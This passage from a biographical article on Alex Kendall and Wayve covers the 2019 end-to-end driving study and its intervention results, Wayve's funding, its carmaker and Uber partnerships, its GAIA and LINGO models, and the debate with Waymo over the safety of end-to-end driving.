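The network received camera images and a command to go straight, turn left or turn right. The command also dealt with the problem of averaging a left turn and a right turn, which Kendall had raised in his thesis. For both steering and speed, the network output a current value *y* and a rate of change *m*, so its plan for *t* seconds ahead was *y* + *mt*. Training reduced the squared difference between this plan and what the human driver did. For example, if the network outputs a speed of 8 metres per second, falling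 by 2 every second, its planned speed after half a second is 7. If the human had slowed to 6 by then, the squared error would be 1.

Extra information could make the driving worse. When the team gave the network the car's current speed, it learned to repeat that speed, which is nearly always a good prediction of the next moment, so a stationary car stayed stationary. Researchers call this causal confusion. Information about motion in the images posed the same risk, so the team added random noise to it about half the time during training, which let the network use the motion without relying on it alone.

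The tests used two routes of about 1 km each in the same city. A safety operator judged when to intervene, and the cars drove 34.4 km in all, including 9.2 km behind another Wayve test car that stopped from time to time. The other 25.2 km gave these results:

| Version of the network | Distance driven | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 5.1 km | 222 |
| Three cameras | 5.8 km | 306 |
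| Three cameras and motion | 5.3 km | 253 |
| One camera, first 75% of the data | 2.8 km | 154 |
| One camera, first 50% of the data | 2.6 km | 67 |
| One camera, first 25% of the data | 0.9 km | 44 |
| One camera, all layers trained from scratch | 0.8 km | 30 |
| One camera, pretrained perception, all layers then trained together | 0.3 km | 26 |
| One camera, finished network then fine-tuned as a whole | 1.6 km | 177 |

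At the human drivers' average speed, 306 metres takes about 50 seconds. The best drive covered nearly 2 km without help, but the car was still far from being able to drive without an operator. Differences between the top three rows may be partly due to chance, since each row is based on only about 20 interventions. Motion information seemed to help with other vehicles, raising the rate of successful stops behind the test car from 65% to 81%.

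The drop in performance with less data is much larger, and Hawke and colleagues take it as a sign that more data would help. But they removed the most recent recordings first. The recordings ended in winter and the tests took place in spring, so the smaller datasets were also further from the test conditions, and season may explain part of the drop.

The network trained entirely from scratch drove only 30 metres per intervention, the most awkward result for a company committed to end-to-end learning. For the better versions, the team first trained a perception section on public datasets to label pixels and estimate depth, drawing on Kendall's doctoral work. In most of them, the team then froze that section while training the rest. Hawke and colleagues conclude that training perception first works significantly better than training everything from the driving data. They attribute this to the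 driving dataset being too small to cover the variety of real streets. The networks trained from scratch drove about as well as the others in shade but poorly in bright sunlight.

Wayve's move from linked components to one network was less abrupt than its slogans suggest. The company still trained perception first and kept its outputs visible, both part of the compromise in the 2017 safety paper. But it dropped that paper's main proposal, that each component should pass its uncertainty to the next. The 2019 network passed on internal features and produced a single plan, with no measure of how far to trust it.

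Hawke and colleagues also found only a weak link between a network's errors on recorded driving and its performance on the road. Of the top three versions, the one with three cameras had the largest errors on recorded data but drove furthest between interventions. The one-camera version did much better in simulation than on real streets, so simulation was too easy a test. Hawke and colleagues therefore name reliable testing away from the road as an important area for research.

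Another objection at the time was that a network might copy human drivers' bad habits. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) lists this as a weakness of two systems that learned personal driving styles in simulation. The objection also applies to Wayve's method, since the network was trained to match eight drivers who had no special instructions.

Hawke and colleagues describe their network as the first, to their knowledge, to learn full control of a real vehicle in complex city driving while following a chosen route. Codevilla and colleagues had combined steering, speed and route commands earlier, but on their small truck and without traffic. In spring 2019 Wayve had publicised a car that used cameras and a simple 2D map to drive on roads it had never driven before, a feat the University of Cambridge calls "unprecedented". The timing suggests that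 this was the system in the paper. If so, the roads were not entirely new to it, because Hawke and colleagues note that the training data overlapped with some sections of the test routes.

### Investors, London and a new chief executive

Wayve introduced itself to the press in May 2018, when it had about ten employees. Its early investors included the venture funds Compound, Fly Ventures and firstminute capital. Ghahramani, by then also Uber's chief scientist, and the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel backed it too. In November 2018 the company won the start-up competition at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon.

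In November 2019 Wayve raised $20 million in a Series A round led by Eclipse Ventures, a Silicon Valley firm. Balderton Capital joined the existing investors. According to the University of Cambridge, it was the first time a leading Silicon Valley venture fund had led a Series A for a European self-driving company. Wayve had recently moved from Cambridge to London, and it planned to spend the money on a pilot fleet in the city centre.

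Some sources date the London trials to 2019, because they were announced that November, and others to 2020. *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, an article in the Royal Academy of Engineering's magazine Ingenia, says the cars have driven in London since 2020, with the safety operators that the law required. The University of Auckland calls Wayve the first company to test self-driving vehicles in central London. The city's streets were a harder test than the grid-like routes in the 2019 paper. Kendall told Ingenia that London is "one of the hardest driving environments", with its narrow roads, parked cars and pedestrians who step out without warning.

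Shah left Wayve in 2020 and Kendall became chief executive, probably after the Washington Post item that March. During the pandemic Kendall was in New Zealand for about nine months and worked from midnight to around midday to match London hours. The company took cars to employees' homes so they could keep testing on nearby streets.

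## Chief executive of Wayve, 2020–2026

When Kendall became chief executive in 2020, Wayve had test cars in London but no product to sell yet. By the end of 2026 Wayve had agreements with Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz, and Uber passengers in London were riding in cars that ran its software.

### Software for other companies' cars

Wayve licenses its software, the AI Driver, to carmakers rather than building cars itself, and gives them tools to adjust how the software drives in a particular model or brand. In February, Wayve (2026) set out an arrangement for robotaxis in which a carmaker supplies the vehicle, Wayve supplies the software, and Uber owns and runs the fleet. Kendall argues that self-driving will not spread through "city-by-city robotaxi deployments alone", and that a supplier to many brands can grow with less capital.

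Wayve has a market partly because carmakers have struggled to develop self-driving technology themselves. General Motors, Ford and Stellantis all gave up expensive self-driving projects, as Zawya reported. But Wayve's customers also have alternatives. Uber works with more than 30 autonomous vehicle companies, according to Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026). Mercedes has three separate self-driving systems, according to Electrek's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026).

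Wayve calls its approach AV2.0, meaning self-driving that relies on end-to-end learning instead of HD maps and hand-written rules. The company trains a foundation model, a very large network, on driving data from more than 70 countries, whereas its 2019 network learned from 27 hours of driving in one city. Wayve then distils the foundation model into a smaller network that is trained to reproduce its behaviour and can run on a computer in the car.

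As a supplier, Wayve can't dictate the hardware, so its software has to work with whatever sensors and chips a carmaker has chosen. Tesla also uses end-to-end learning but relies on cameras alone. Wayve has added radar to its latest system, according to Electrek, and Nissan's planned version includes a lidar, a sensor Kendall had once wanted to avoid. In April 2026 the chip companies AMD, Arm and Qualcomm invested $60 million in Wayve. In a statement published by Sharecast News (2026), Kendall said carmakers need "design choice and supply chain flexibility".

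Wayve's main evidence that its software can drive in new places is a 2025 tour in which one version drove in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan. Wayve calls this "zero-shot" driving because it did not fine-tune the software for any city beforehand. The company says it had no earlier driving data from 219 of the cities, less than 10 km from each of another 260, and less than 100 km from each of a further 81. Strictly speaking, only the 219 were new to the software, although 10 km of driving covers very little of a city.

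A more serious gap is that the company's announcement, unlike the 2019 paper, gives no figure for how often a safety operator had to take over, so outsiders cannot tell how well the car drove.

### Funding and staff

Wayve raised $200 million in January 2022, ten times the size of its 2019 round, and $1.05 billion in May 2024 in a round led by SoftBank. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the 2024 round the biggest investment yet in a UK AI company, Fortune (2024) reported. It was also well above the $500 million and $415 million that two better-known European AI companies, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, had raised a few months earlier.

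Wayve raised $1.2 billion in February 2026. Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis took part. Uber also promised more money if Wayve reaches certain milestones. Some reports give the total as $1.5 billion, a figure from the same announcement that includes this promise. The difference between the two figures suggests that Uber promised about $300 million.

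The usual figure for Wayve's total funding, $2.8 billion, seems to include Uber's conditional money. The rounds of 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026 add up to $2.77 billion with that money and $2.47 billion without it. The Next Web's *AMD, Arm, and Qualcomm invest $60M in Wayve* includes the chip companies' April investment in the latest round's $1.2 billion total, whereas Sharecast News adds it to $1.2 billion already raised.

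The February round valued Wayve at $8.6 billion including the new money, so $1.2 billion bought about 14% of the company. Kendall told Reuters that Wayve still had the "vast majority" of its 2024 funding, and he called the total a "war chest" for keeping products on the market for decades, according to Zawya. The valuation rests on expected sales. Tech.eu's *Wayve sees leap in headcount to 650, amid expansion into new markets* (2025) reported that Wayve made a pre-tax loss of £62 million in 2024 and had no material revenue.

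The same article puts the staff at 263 in August 2024 and about 650 in July 2025, when Wayve was opening test centres in Germany and Japan. Figures for 2026 are less certain. *Wayve*, kvynlim's online analysis of the company's technology, gives 833 for January. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Wayve?* estimates 966 for March, but its growth rate implies about 885 a year earlier, far above the number in Tech.eu. The estimate may be too high or include people Wayve does not count as staff.

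### Senior colleagues and new research

Kendall recruited several senior colleagues from computer vision. Vijay Badrinarayanan, who was first author on the SegNet paper, is vice president of AI. Jamie Shotton joined from Microsoft as chief scientist. At Microsoft he had helped develop body tracking for the Kinect games sensor and had led the work on the rival method that was far more accurate than PoseNet indoors. Cipolla had supervised Shotton's doctorate as well as Kendall's.

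Erez Dagan, who joined Wayve as president, had been a senior executive at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver assistance systems to many carmakers. He brought experience of selling to the car industry, which Kendall and the rest of the founding team lacked.

Wayve developed two families of models to support its driving software. One of them, GAIA, is a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will develop. Given a short video, a text description or a planned manoeuvre, it generates realistic video of the driving that follows. Wayve presented the first version in 2023, after training it on about 4,700 hours of driving in London.

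Engineers can use such a model to simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a cyclist swerving in heavy rain, and see how the driving software responds. Wayve's simulator was too easy a test in 2019, and more realistic video could help fix that. But GAIA also learned from recorded driving, so its predictions may be least reliable for the rare events that engineers most want to test.

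Wayve's LINGO models connect driving with language. Wayve trained the first version partly on commentary from drivers who explained their actions as they drove, and it could answer questions such as why the car was slowing down. LINGO-2, from 2024, could also produce driving commands and follow written instructions. Commentary such as "I'm slowing down because that pedestrian may cross" identifies the cause of the braking, which a recording of the controls does not. This could reduce the causal confusion that had kept the 2019 car stationary.

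LINGO's answers are weaker evidence of how the car makes decisions, because a network can generate a plausible reason for braking that had no effect on the braking. If the stated reason is a pedestrian, engineers could test it by removing the pedestrian from a simulated scene and checking whether the car still slows down.

Kendall calls this wider field embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car or robot. He presents self-driving as its first major use, with other kinds of robots to follow. But all of Wayve's announced customers want its technology for road vehicles, and in February 2026 Kendall described the company's market as "every vehicle that moves".

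### What is running and what is planned

The car industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. "L2+" is an informal name for more capable versions, including those that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. At Level 3 drivers may look away under set conditions but must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its permitted area.

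| Partner | Vehicles | Automation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, London | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Supervised by a licensed driver | Running since 3 September 2026 |
| Uber and Nissan, Tokyo | Nissan Leaf | Supervised at first | Planned for late 2026 |
| Nissan | Production cars, including the Elgrand | L2+ driver assistance | Planned for the year ending March 2028 |
| Mercedes-Benz | Production cars, no models named | Driver assistance, no level stated | Planned by about September 2028 |
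| Stellantis and Uber | Robotaxis | Level 4 intended | Announced in June 2026 |

In London, anyone who orders one of three standard types of Uber may get a Wayve car at no extra cost, and can switch to an ordinary one before it arrives. The cars go anywhere in the city except the airports. Transport for London approved up to 15 of them for one year. Before the launch, more than 140,000 people had chosen a setting in the app that made a Wayve ride more likely. But in a YouGov survey of 1,053 London adults that June, 42% opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29% supported them, as Nordqvist reports.

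Removing the human driver would require a national permit, which Transport for London must agree to. The government opened applications for pilot services in May 2026 and plans to bring the full Automated Vehicles Act into force in the second half of 2027.

Uber and Wayve plan to operate in 12 markets, according to Electrek's *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (2026). In February, Zawya reported that Kendall said robotaxis would reach ten cities during 2026. In its own announcement that month, Wayve promised only London in 2026 and other markets later. London appears to have been the only market open by early December.

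The next city is Tokyo, where a pilot is planned for late 2026 under a memorandum that Uber, Wayve and Nissan signed in March. It is subject to regulatory approval and will have a safety operator in each car, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Wayve, and Nissan are bringing robotaxis to Tokyo*. Uber needed a licensed taxi partner, and the operator Hinomaru Kotsu took that role in August, according to the OECD's *Uber and Hinomaru Kotsu Partner for Tokyo Robotaxi Pilot Using AI Technology* (2026). News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) still reported that the pilot was expected to start by the end of the year, but it appears not to have begun by early December.

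The plans for private cars involve less automation but could put the software in far more vehicles. Nissan will use it in ProPILOT, its driver assistance system. Mercedes already sells a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, which lets drivers look away from the road at up to 95 km/h. According to Popa, it works only in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind another vehicle, and at temperatures above 4°C. Wayve's software will cover whole journeys through cities and on motorways, but the driver will have to watch the road throughout.

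### The dispute over safety

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now uses end-to-end AI too, but combines it with maps and hand-written rules. It told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Waymo has a commercial interest in defending its more laborious method, but it also has much more experience than Wayve of driving without a human at the wheel. Claims Journal, which carried the Reuters article, says Waymo offers paid rides in about a dozen cities. All of Wayve's public rides so far have had a driver ready to take over.

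Doubts at Nissan may matter more to Wayve, because they come from a customer. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". This matters to a carmaker because after a crash its engineers have to show that they have fixed the cause. They can retrain a network on similar cases and test it again, but the retraining may change its behaviour in other situations.

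Wayve's answer has two parts. First, its software produces a "safety map" of the traffic as it develops and identifies safe paths through it. Engineers can inspect this map, much as the 2017 safety paper had recommended. It only partly addresses Akashi's complaint, because a map can show which path the software classifies as safe without showing why. If one network produces both the map and the driving decisions, the same mistake could affect both.

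Second, Wayve argues that rules are least useful in the most difficult driving situations. Badrinarayanan told Reuters that when events are hard to predict, the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle". For example, a rule against crossing a solid white line would trap a car behind a broken-down lorry unless an engineer had written an exception. That exception would need its own limits, for oncoming traffic or a police officer directing cars. Badrinarayanan said human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next.

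The argument is reasonable, but the difficulty then becomes recognising that a situation is unfamiliar, a problem Kendall had worked on in his doctorate without fully solving. If the software doesn't detect that a scene is unusual, nothing prompts the car to slow down. Rules that work poorly in rare cases can also still be useful in common ones, such as stopping at a red light, which is roughly why Waymo keeps them.

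Two academics whom Reuters interviewed sided with neither company. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop and deploy, but would not call either technology safer. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thinks Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one of several that may work. He thinks that deploying driverless cars safely across the United States, including Waymo's, will take at least another decade and probably require new inventions.

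### Honours and present role

Kendall received several honours before members of the public could ride in a Wayve car. In 2020 Forbes included him in its 30 Under 30, and the University of Auckland included him in its 40 Under 40. The 2025 New Year Honours recognised him for services to artificial intelligence with an award that kvynlim lists as an OBE. The same source lists him among MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35. Later in 2025 the Royal Academy of Engineering awarded him its Princess Royal Silver Medal, which recognises engineers whose work has led to commercial success.

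Kendall remains chief executive. Much of his public work in 2026 has involved investors, carmakers and governments. In May, Wayve signed an agreement with the British government on developing self-driving technology in the country. Kendall said it would help create thousands of skilled jobs (Lancefield, 2026, *Wayve agrees deal with UK government to boost self-driving car tech*). He still demonstrates the product himself, and for Reuters he sat in the driver's seat of a Mustang Mach-E while it drove through neighbourhoods in the San Francisco Bay Area.

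Kendall is responsible for turning Wayve's agreements with carmakers into cars that people can buy, and for expanding the Uber service beyond London. Wayve still plans to float on the stock market in the long term, but he told Reuters in February that the company had a lot of work to do to "earn the right to have that conversation".
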